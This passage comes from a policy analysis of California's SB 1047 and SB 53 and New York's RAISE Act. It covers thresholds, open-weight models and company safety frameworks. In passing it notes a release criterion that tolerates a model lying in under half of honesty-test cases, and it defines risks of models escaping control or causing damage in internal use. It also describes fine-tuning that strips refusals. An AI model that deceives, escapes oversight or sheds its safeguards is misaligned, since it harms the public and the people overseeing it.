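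Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a law firm's analysis from January 2026, concludes that startups and early-stage companies were probably outside both the original definition and the expected amendment. For this laboratory, that is wrong about the original definition, which was based on spending rather than revenue, and only partly right about the amendment. The change from spending to revenue moved the laboratory from the full set of duties to the lower tier. It also brought in some developers that the original act had left out, those whose 10^26 run costs less than $100 million. On balance, the amendment made the law easier on a newcomer at the frontier, the opposite of what one would expect if it were meant to shut newcomers out.

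A foreign developer, such as a company in China or France, could fall under both current laws if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and posted the weights online. SB 53 isn't limited to companies in California, as Gluck notes. Both laws count making a model available for others to use, modify or copy as deployment, so publishing the weights qualifies. New York's law applies once the model is deployed or operates even partly in the state, and people there can download the weights. The original RAISE Act would also have required the developer to value its computing at American cloud prices, so cheap electricity or subsidized chips at home would not have kept it below the cost threshold.

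A foreign laboratory owned by a large electronics or internet group would count the group's revenue and fall in the upper tier, while an independent one with few sales would fall in the lower. A state attorney general would have difficulty collecting a penalty from a company with no office or assets in the United States. If foreign developers ignored the laws, the burden would fall on American companies, including OpenAI and Google, while some of their strongest open-weight competitors escaped it. Incumbents that wanted protection from open-weight rivals would have little reason to design a law that way.

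Every version fully covers a large technology company with a frontier model. A company that has never trained a model above the threshold is not a frontier developer, even if it has $100 billion in revenue and buys access to such a model. SB 1047 would still have applied to some of these companies, because it required operators of large computing clusters to check on customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such duty, so they do not cover a cloud company that only rents out its machines.

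The upper tier also covers companies that are new to AI but established in other industries. A carmaker or bank that trained its first frontier model would have the full duties from the start, because the revenue test counts everything the group sells. Having to file a few reports would be unlikely to keep such a company out of the market.

### How many companies

Published counts of covered companies range from two to eight. A 2025 FAQ gives two. In June 2025, MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* named five developers as the targets of the original RAISE Act: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. A Brookings Institution article gives five to eight, but also states that no existing model meets the threshold. Estimates by the research group Epoch AI contradict this, placing the training compute of some models above 10^26 operations.

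Brookings's two statements are hard to reconcile. If no model had crossed the computing threshold, the only frontier developers would be companies then training a model intended to cross it. The figure of five to eight makes more sense as a count of companies with the money and ambition to build such models. A count of five is compatible with that figure, and MultiState's list seems to be an illustration of whom the bill was aimed at, not the result of a calculation for each company. A count of two is too low for the companies building frontier models in 2025, unless it includes only those that had certainly passed both the computing and revenue thresholds at an early date.

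Some of the disagreement arises because neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires developers to publish the number of operations in their training runs. Outsiders have to estimate it from hardware, training time and model size. The definitions are also ambiguous. SB 53 counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification, but it doesn't mention the computing used to generate training data.

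New York's amended act requires the state to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, which will soon give a firmer count of the upper tier. The Paypers gives January 1, 2027 as the deadline for registering and names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must do so. Lower-tier developers matter most to the claim about startups, but they don't have to register, so they won't be on the list and nobody will be able to look up how many there are.

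By any of these counts, the laws' full duties fall on a handful of very rich companies, so it is hard to argue that the laws burden startups in general. They could still discourage the next company that would otherwise have joined that group.

### Growing into coverage

Dean Ball's warning that a threshold set at today's frontier will later catch smaller firms is a reasonable concern about SB 53. Its computing threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature changes it. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, so that "frontier model" keeps up with the actual frontier and "large frontier developer" means a well-resourced one. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and must take input from the open-source community. But the legislature can ignore its recommendations.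 An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. That would have been faster, but the attorney general could probably have lowered the threshold as well as raised it.

New York gives its regulator more freedom than California does. The new office can write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, while California relies on its legislature to update the definitions, a difference Gluck also highlights. New York's rulemaking clause doesn't mention changing the thresholds. From 2028, the office must include any recommended updates to the act in an annual report.

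The $500 million revenue threshold will gradually cover smaller companies, since neither law adjusts it for inflation. If prices rise 3 percent a year, in ten years it will be worth about $372 million in today's money. A company of that size still has a finance department and lawyers. SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation, $1 million, is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the upper tier begins. The original RAISE Act was much harsher on growing companies, because it had no revenue test and allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation. A laboratory with $5 million in sales could have owed twice its annual revenue.

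A revenue threshold creates a sudden jump in obligations. A frontier developer with $499 million in sales publishes a short report, while one with $501 million must meet all the upper tier's requirements, including a safety framework and risk assessments. If the difference costs $1 million a year and the company keeps 10 percent of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it would need sales of about $510 million to be as well off as it was just below the threshold. A company that expected to stop growing within that narrow range would have a reason to hold back. A frontier AI company seems unlikely to plan to stop there, but the jump would matter more if compliance cost tens of millions.

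The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million in December enters the upper tier in January. Its monthly accounts would show that it was approaching the threshold, but a good framework takes time to write, and neither law gives a newly large developer a grace period.

For safety, the revenue threshold has a more serious defect. A laboratory could raise billions of dollars, train the most dangerous model in the world, sell nothing, and have only the lower tier's duties under California's law. A legislature mainly concerned with risk would probably have based the threshold on spending, as New York first did. Choosing revenue makes sense if legislators wanted to spare new companies and were willing to give up some coverage to do it. SB 53's findings include that aim, stating that legislation should track the frontier "while avoiding burdening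 smaller companies behind the frontier".

### Newsom's objection

The best-known official criticism of SB 1047's threshold was that it exempted too many small models. In his veto message, Newsom argued that a bill aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model. Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* summarizes this objection as saying that the bill would have missed smaller models in high-risk settings and overregulated large ones in harmless settings.

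The Heritage Foundation thought that SB 1047 would crush developers with few resources, while Newsom thought that it wrongly spared them. Newsom's objection is nearly the opposite of the charge of regulatory capture. A person could consistently hold both objections only if they thought that the bill covered the wrong small companies, or that the state should regulate uses of AI and not training. Lowering the threshold would have addressed Newsom's objection, but it would also have made the complaint about small developers true.

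The number of operations used to train a model is an imperfect proxy for its danger. It misses gains from better algorithms, which worried Anderljung and colleagues, and gains that come after training, such as those from letting a model work longer on each question. A very large model may also be used for nothing more harmful than writing advertisements, although SB 53 at least covers only general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can predict at the start.

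A better measure of danger could easily be worse for startups. To sort models by capability, a state would have to require tests, and every developer whose model might be dangerous would have to run them, even if the model turned out to be harmless. Under a computing threshold, a developer far below the line knows without any tests that the law doesn't apply. Rules based on use would shift the burden to companies such as a hospital-software startup that calls a model through an API. That startup has no duties under any of the three bills.

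Newsom nonetheless signed SB 53, which keeps the computing threshold and also doesn't regulate models according to how people use them. The bill addresses his concern about small models only in a legislative finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

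## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and distillation

None of the three bills imposed duties on a startup that fine-tuned someone else's open-weight model, unless the fine-tuning was enormous. But a law could still hurt the startup by making the original developer unwilling to publish the model. Another version of the capture charge is that, by discouraging such releases, the bills protected companies with closed models from open competitors.

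### Who answered for a modified model

SB 1047 assigned responsibility for models that one company trained and another changed. Under the California Legislature's final text, the second company became the developer of a new covered model if its fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. For smaller changes, the original developer stayed responsible, and the altered model counted as a "covered model derivative". Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software were also derivatives.

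At the computing price assumed earlier, reaching the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $42 million. The $10 million condition would therefore have added nothing to that threshold until the price of computing fell by about three quarters.

| Fine-tuning run | Approximate cost | Status under the literal definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations | $14,000 | Neither a covered model nor a derivative |
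| 10^25 operations | $14 million | Derivative; original developer responsible |
| 4 × 10^25 operations | $56 million | New covered model; fine-tuner responsible |

The first row looks like a drafting mistake. The bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which left out the cheap changes that most people make, including those that remove safeguards. But another clause required the developer's safety protocol to describe how it tested for the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, whatever the cost. Supporters and critics both assumed that the original developer would be responsible for cheap fine-tunes. A court would probably have agreed, though a defendant could have used the wording to argue otherwise.

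Wiener cited the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning as a response to the open-source community's concerns, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). A startup that spent $5 million fine-tuning another company's model would have had no duties. A higher threshold also made the original developer, which had spent over $100 million on training, responsible for more of the changes others made to its model. This division favored startups over the large company whose model they used.

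### Shutting down copies

Under SB 1047, a developer had to be able to shut down a covered model before starting to train it. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and other organizations that promotes open models, objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* to an early version of this requirement, which also covered all of the model's derivatives. A developer cannot shut down a model and all its derivatives once other people have downloaded the weights.

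The final text solved the problem by defining a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and stopping any covered model or derivative "controlled by a developer". That definition excludes copies that other people run on their own machines. In the op-ed *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) wrote that the exception was meant to make compliance possible for open-source developers. He was defending the bill, and Wiener's office had helped to arrange the op-ed, but his description matches the text.

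Bengio was answering Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped lead AI research at Google. In an op-ed for *Fortune*, Li (2024) wrote that the bill required a "kill switch" in every model above the threshold. She feared that developers would hesitate to build on programs that someone else might delete, and that students would lose access to the models they learn from. Like Bengio, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the duty did not apply to open models once they had left the original developer's control.

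Bengio and Marcus were right about this. Nothing in the final bill required Meta to disable a model on a startup's own servers, or gave it the power to. Li's fear had some basis in a separate rule for companies that rent out large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the company would have had to be able to shut down whatever that customer was training or running. The rule would have applied to both open and closed models, and few startups rent computing on that scale.

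### Liability after release

Two other duties did not depend on control. Before releasing a model, a developer had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards that would prevent the model and its derivatives from causing a critical harm, such as a biological attack with mass casualties. It also could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm. The AI Alliance had asked legislators to limit developers' obligations to what they could control, but these two duties had no such limit. It had also asked them to make an exemption for less hazardous models workable, but amendments proposed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection eliminated the exemption.

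Opponents argued that developers who could not control a model after release would withhold it rather than accept liability. In July, *Fortune* (2024) listed Li, Google Brain founder Andrew Ng and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, among the bill's critics. It reported that opponents feared liability for models that customers had modified and expected power over AI to pass to a few rich companies. Li thought no developer could predict every use of a model. The startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). An open letter to Newsom, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, predicted harm to open-source development and then to small businesses. The AI Alliance connected the two, arguing that smaller companies often rely on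 models that larger ones create, and that compliance costs might discourage the larger ones from publishing them.

SB 1047 could have made a developer liable for harm done with a modified version of its model. Suppose Meta had published a covered model that refused to help people make biological weapons, and someone spent $50,000 on fine-tuning to remove the refusals, then used the model in an attack that killed hundreds of people. California's attorney general could have sued Meta. The outcome would have depended on whether the model materially enabled the attack, whether an ordinary person could have found the same information elsewhere, and whether Meta had taken reasonable care before release, for instance by testing how easily a user could remove the safeguards. If Meta had lost, it could have owed damages and a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the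 model.

Jon Askonas complained, in the statements the Chamber of Progress collected, that developers of open models would be liable indefinitely for any hostile retraining. He was right that the liability had no end date, but it would not have covered every case, because a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have violated these duties even if somebody later misused its model.

Still, the same standard would have been harder for an open-weight developer to meet. A closed developer can watch for suspicious requests and cut off the user, while an open-weight developer has to put all its safeguards in place before release. In judging reasonable care, a court could consider whether a company's safety protocol was inferior to those of developers with comparably powerful models, many of which would have been closed. The bill also voided contract terms that shifted liability to users,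 so Meta could not have used its license to pass the risk to people who downloaded the model.

The sponsors replied in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, written for an earlier version of the bill, that a developer could open-source any covered model after safety tests if it reasonably determined that the model lacked certain highly hazardous capabilities. That is a fair answer for a model that passes the tests, and some supporters accepted that the weights of a model that fails might not be released. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, conceded that the bill could stop a company from releasing weights if it could not take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, and that the company would probably be Meta. Bengio conceded that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise".

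Both sides accepted that SB 1047 might block an open release, but they disagreed about whether developers should publish a model that failed the bill's test. Bengio thought they should not, because they cannot take back published weights. He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a large scale to generate child pornography, although that harm would not have met the bill's definition of a critical harm. If Bengio is right, the heavier burden on open models reflects a real difference in danger, unlike the Texas truck limits that Stigler studied.

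Thezvi added that a negligent developer could already be sued under ordinary law, so the bill created less new liability than its critics supposed. This is probably partly true, but it was unclear how courts would apply negligence law to a published model that a criminal had altered. SB 1047 would have replaced some of that uncertainty with written duties and a public official to enforce them, and a cautious company might well have published less as a result.

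### An incumbent's open models

Meta had the most to lose from SB 1047, and it opposed the bill. It was an incumbent, and was then the main American developer of open-weight models. If the bill had persuaded Meta to keep its next model closed, the most likely winners would have been OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which sold access to closed models and would have had one less free alternative to compete with. Startups that used Meta's models would have been hurt. But because some large companies would have gained at another's expense, as in the theory of raising rivals' costs, this harm does not fit the claim that the bill protected incumbents as a group.

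The size of the loss is hard to judge. More than 600 derivatives of Meta's Llama 3 were already available when the AI Alliance wrote its statement, which suggests how many developers depended on such releases. The AI Alliance also acknowledged that no openly available model had reached 10^26 operations, so SB 1047 would not have covered any of them, and startups could have kept using them. But startups could have lost access to later, more capable models if Meta had decided that the liability was too great. They would then have had to pay for a closed model or use an older open one. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody can know what Meta would have done.

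### The $5 million claim

New York's original RAISE Act added a rule on distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's ability with far fewer operations, so a capable model can fall below a law's computing threshold. The act as passed therefore defined frontier models to include any model above its main computing and cost thresholds, and any model distilled from one of those if the distilled model's computing cost more than $5 million.

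The $5 million figure alarmed critics of New York's RAISE Act. On a page opposing the act, the AI Alliance claimed that developers who spent more than $5 million in computing costs on a frontier model, or on a model distilled from one, "are obligated by the Act". The law firm BurgherGray, in *New York's RAISE Act: A Critical Assessment* (2026), claimed that a startup with $30 million in capital that had spent $5 million on distillation would have to write and maintain safety protocols for catastrophic scenarios.

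Both claims about the $5 million are wrong. Under the New York State Senate's text, the act's duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have both a frontier model and over $100 million in total spending on computing to train such models. The law firm Hunton states both conditions correctly in *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. If the startup in BurgherGray's example spent slightly more than $5 million, it would have met the first condition but fallen about $95 million short of the second, which it could not have met even by spending all its capital. A company that only distilled models would have needed, for example, nine at $12 million each to meet the second condition.

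On its page, the AI Alliance explained the term "frontier model" in a footnote but left out the separate test for a large developer. It also criticized the act for covering only large developers and excluding smaller foreign ones. That complaint is hard to reconcile with a $5 million threshold, which a foreign company could easily cross.

An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill may have contributed to the confusion by putting the $5 million figure in the definition of a large developer. That definition required both a frontier model costing more than $5 million and total spending above $100 million, so spending $5 million was not enough under that version either.

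In practice, the clause would have extended the duties of already covered companies to their smaller models. If Google had spent $20 million distilling a compact model from its largest one, it would have needed a safety protocol for the compact model too. The clause would not have affected a startup doing the same work.

The AI Alliance had a better case on behalf of large open-weight developers. RAISE as passed had no shutdown duty, but it banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required a developer's protocol to describe how the developer tested whether others could modify its model or use it to create another frontier model. The Alliance also objected that developers would have to monitor downstream use and report incidents within 72 hours, which it called infeasible for open models. This overstated the duty, because the 72 hours began when a developer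 learned of an incident or of facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred, and the act did not require developers to search for incidents.

RAISE also gave developers a defense that SB 1047 lacked. Harm done by a person using the model counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. Prevention could include an "alternative design", and a court might have had to decide whether keeping the weights private was one, which would have given open-weight developers reason to worry.

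### Open-weight releases under the current laws

Hochul criticized the act in her signing memorandum for imposing broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments then removed the distillation clause and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

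Neither current law requires a developer to be able to shut a model down or makes the original developer responsible for preventing harm from other people's versions. Publishing the weights counts as deployment, so a frontier developer must publish its transparency report by the time it posts them. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments, and its safety framework must describe how it reviews those assessments before deciding to deploy. These requirements are the same for closed models. The framework must also cover the security of model weights, but the New York text (New York State Senate, 2026) and California's both limit this to "unreleased" weights.

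Some duties continue after release. An open-weight developer still has to report a critical safety incident, such as a death that results when its model escapes control. The developer may find out late, or never, because it cannot see what people do with their copies. SB 53 reduces this disadvantage by starting the 15-day reporting period when the developer discovers the incident.

Companies that build on open models have even less to do. Fine-tuning counts toward the 10^26 operations, but New York's definition requires that the developer itself has used, or intends to use, that much computing on the model, so adjusting a frontier model doesn't by itself make a company a frontier developer. Gluck summarizes California's definition in similar terms. A startup could spend the equivalent of $42 million on fine-tuning, enough to make it a developer under SB 1047, and still be at less than a third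 of the threshold. Distilled models get no special treatment and count only if their own training was large enough.

This leaves a gap in safety coverage that benefits open-weight developers and the startups that use their models. If a small company removes the safeguards from a published frontier model and releases its own version, it has no duties under either law. The original developer must report a critical safety incident it discovers, but does not have to test the altered version or write a new transparency report for it.

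## What the bills required and what large developers already did

SB 53 may have mostly turned the incumbents' own practices into law. One of its findings is that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the writing and publishing of safety frameworks as a best practice, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a letter in which Anthropic wrote that the bill "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow".

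According to the same finding, however, not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. The gap in reporting between the best and worst developers largely determines who had to change.

### The Seoul commitments and the company frameworks

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nobody could enforce the commitments, but each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

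Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta published its first in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then and finished its framework on August 20, less than four weeks before the legislature passed SB 53.

| Subject | SB 53's duty for a large frontier developer | Seoul commitment | The five companies in September 2025 |
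|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Publish one by February 2025 | All had one |
| Capability thresholds | Describe how it sets them and tests for them | Set thresholds for intolerable risk | All had some, on different subjects |
| Mitigations | Describe how it applies them and reviews them before deployment | Explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds | All described some |
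| Outside assessment | Describe how it uses third parties | Consider outside evaluations as appropriate | Common at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; much less public evidence at Meta and xAI |
| Security of weights | Describe how it protects unreleased weights | Invest in protecting unreleased weights | All addressed security, often in general terms |
| Internal use | Describe how it assesses and manages the risk | No separate promise | Uneven |
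| Report on each model | Publish by the day of release, with summaries of risk assessments | Report capabilities and limits publicly | Usual, but sometimes late or missing |
| Incident response | Describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold | Some procedures, few of them for incidents as SB 53 defines them |

A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do and what the company will do if tests show that it can. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, rated a model "High" if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI would then release the model only with safeguards that it judged sufficient. xAI instead used scores on published tests. One of its release criteria was that a model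 lied in fewer than half the cases in a test of honesty under pressure. This is a low standard, but it would satisfy SB 53.

None of the five frameworks matched SB 53 exactly. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but set no threshold for loss of control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds for weapons and for models that could automate AI research, but only kept cyberattacks under review. Both companies therefore had something to add, though extending an existing framework is much less work than writing the first one.

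The gap between the requirements and existing practice was larger for internal use. A developer may use a new model in its own research for months before any customer can buy it, and a model with access to the company's code and computers could do damage during that time. OpenAI's framework covered agents used only inside the company if they were a substantial advance in capability. Google DeepMind extended its framework to large internal deployments on September 22, nine days after the legislature passed SB 53. Whether or not the bill prompted that change, covering internal use was too new in 2025 to be an industry standard.

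### Late and missing system cards

A system card counts as a transparency report under SB 53, so Anthropic and OpenAI could mostly keep publishing what they already did. But the committee complained that these documents "vary widely in detail and depth", which could make some models look safer than others only because their developers reported differently.

Developers also differed in when, and whether, they published model or system cards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

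SB 53 requires a report by the time a developer deploys a frontier model, so a card that came weeks late would have broken the law if training the model had taken more than 10^26 operations. Google had called its release experimental, and the law does exempt access given primarily for developing or evaluating a model, but a court would probably not extend that exemption to a product offered to paying subscribers. OpenAI could still have released GPT-4.1 without a card, but only if the model was below the compute threshold, regardless of whether the company considered it a frontier model.

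### Studies of existing practice

The closest test of how far companies already met a set of legal requirements comes from Europe. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to show that they comply. For *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Lily Stelling, Mick Yang and colleagues searched the frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies. They looked for passages that matched each measure under the sixteen safety and security commitments in the Code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

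This supports the view that such laws codify existing practice, with two qualifications. Five companies out of more than a dozen is a minority, so a measure could count as having precedent even if most companies did nothing about it. Also, Stelling and her colleagues collected what companies had written but did not check whether they had done it, and warned against reading the results as a finding of legal compliance.

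In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues graded sixteen companies' public behavior using a rubric based on eight commitments that companies had made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Some of those eleven may have had good security and preferred not to describe it, since details would help an attacker, but the study shows that outsiders had no way to tell.

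Stelling, Malcolm Murray and others later graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored only 52 percent. The criteria are demanding, and a low score is not evidence that a company violated SB 53. A framework near the bottom of the range might well comply with the law if it addressed all ten subjects the law lists.

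European law also limits how much SB 53 could have added to developers' duties. The EU presumes that a model trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk, and its duties for such models began to apply in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's Code of Practice, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European rules have no $500 million revenue threshold, so a new laboratory that sold a frontier model in Europe would have had to assess and reduce the model's risks before California required anything of it. Much of what SB 53 requires is therefore new mainly for a developer that stays out of Europe.

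### What developers may decide for themselves

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten subjects, but the committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". For example, a large frontier developer must explain how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't specify a minimum number of assessors, their qualifications or the tests they must run. A company that used them very little could probably comply by accurately describing that policy.

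SB 53 lets a newcomer that has just outgrown the revenue exemption write a framework for its own models and staff, or borrow most of one that Anthropic or Google has already published. This freedom is good evidence against the theory that the law locks in incumbents' methods.

It also gives companies a reason to be vague. A large frontier developer must comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can check a promise to run a named test before every release much more easily than a promise to take appropriate steps. This is the ratchet effect that Puller described, and here it most affects the companies with the most precise commitments. A company that expected SB 53 to pass, and cared only about its own legal exposure, would have wanted a less specific framework.

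### What SB 53 added

Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework risked embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had deceived its customers. SB 53 makes ignoring the framework a violation in itself. A company that promises to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, then skips the test to meet a launch date, violates the law even if the model turns out to be harmless. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on the violation's severity. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers claims a company makes in interviews or on its website.

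The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected in a joint letter that the bill allowed "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". They wanted developers to have at least 60 days to correct a mistake before facing a penalty, which the law does not provide. The complaint has some merit because the penalty clause covers any required document that is not "compliant". But a court has to consider severity, so it is unlikely to impose the maximum for a missing date.

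The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state was also new, at least in the United States. Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and tells the office about. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. State law had no comparable channel, and none of the company frameworks offered the public a substitute. But the duty covers summaries of "any assessment", so how much the state learns depends on how often and how thoroughly a company assesses its internal use.

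SB 53's employee protections respond to a problem seen at OpenAI. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and they could lose their vested shares if they refused. OpenAI abandoned the practice after journalists reported it. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

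A large frontier developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month and share the reports with its directors every quarter. Here, too, practice was behind the law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025 found that of the seven companies it graded, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. (The institute campaigns for AI regulation and supported SB 53, but anyone can check whether a policy is public.)

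### SB 1047's additional duties

SB 1047 would have required far more than companies were doing. Under the California Legislature's final text, before training a model, developers would have had to be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check whether they had followed it, and protect the model against intruders, including well-funded, persistent attackers, who usually work for governments. Before release, they would have had to test the model and keep records that would let someone else repeat the tests. Every year, they would have had to hire an independent auditor, publish a redacted version of the audit, and send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

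Some of the requirements were easy for the leading developers to meet. For example, a company that runs a closed model on its own machines can turn it off. But no large developer was already paying an outside firm to verify each year that it followed its framework. Anthropic came closest in October 2024, when it committed in its policy to an outside review of its procedures about once a year, but Newsom had already vetoed the bill by then. The security requirement would probably also have been expensive for incumbents, since most of them had disclosed little about protecting their model weights when Wang and colleagues graded them.

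The central duties, to take reasonable care and not to release unreasonably risky models, regulated companies' conduct. The ban also applied to a company's own use of the model for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. SB 53 has no equivalent ban. It requires companies to describe how they manage internal use, but would not by itself stop a company from using a model that its own assessment had found dangerous.

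The ban on release resembles the signatories' promise in Seoul, three months before the legislature passed SB 1047, not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. But under the Seoul commitments, a company set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result. SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether the risk was unreasonable, with penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. An incumbent could therefore sincerely support the principle and still risk large losses under the bill. For a model that cost $139 million in computing, the maximum penalty would have been $13.9 million for a first violation and $41.7 million for a later one, in addition to damages.

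SB 1047 also fits the theory about incumbents' methods better than SB 53 does. It required developers to consider "industry best practices" and let courts compare their protocols with their competitors'. A new laboratory might then have had to explain why its testing was less extensive than Google's. The bill limited this risk by making the comparison "relevant but not conclusive", so a smaller company could have argued that its simpler method worked as well. Even so, the established companies' protocols would have been the obvious benchmark, and their lawyers would have known those protocols far better than a newcomer's lawyers did.

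### RAISE before and after amendment

The RAISE Act was initially closer to SB 1047 but ended up closer to SB 53. The version the legislature passed required large developers to write a safety and security protocol before deployment, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to two state agencies. According to Hunton, it also required them to implement safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm and record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

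| Duty | SB 1047 | RAISE as passed | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Protocol, before training | Protocol, before deployment | Framework, for the upper tier | Framework, for the upper tier |
| Conduct | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Safeguards; no deployment at unreasonable risk | Follow its own framework | Follow its own framework |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
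| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Employee protections | Yes, including contractors | No | Yes, for staff who work on these risks | No |
| Highest civil penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

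Published accounts disagree about two of these entries. Cooley attributes the end of RAISE's audit requirement to the chapter amendments, but the requirement seems to have been removed before the legislature passed the act. The definition of permitted redactions mentions an audit report in the New York State Senate's first print of the bill, but only the protocol in the print that passed. The first print also had a section on employees' rights that the later one lacks. The California committee relied on an earlier print when it stated that RAISE protected whistleblowers.

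The amendments added some duties as well as removing others. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the original act had no transparency report and that its protocol was less prescriptive about governance than the framework that replaced it. (The same comparison is mistaken in one respect that matters to startups. It lists summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments among the duties of all frontier developers, whereas the amended text requires them only from large ones.)

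New York now requires more than California in a few places. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, which makes a vague answer riskier. A company that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the state's agreement. Large frontier developers must also file a statement identifying their major owners and share the cost of running the new office. None of these companies had a voluntary equivalent of either duty, but filing an ownership list is ordinary work for a corporate lawyer.

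The narrower definition of an incident probably reduced the burden more than any change in deadlines did. Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count unauthorized access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The company might not have to report the theft to either state, even though its weight-security plan is meant to prevent such thefts.

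### Anthropic's 2026 policy change

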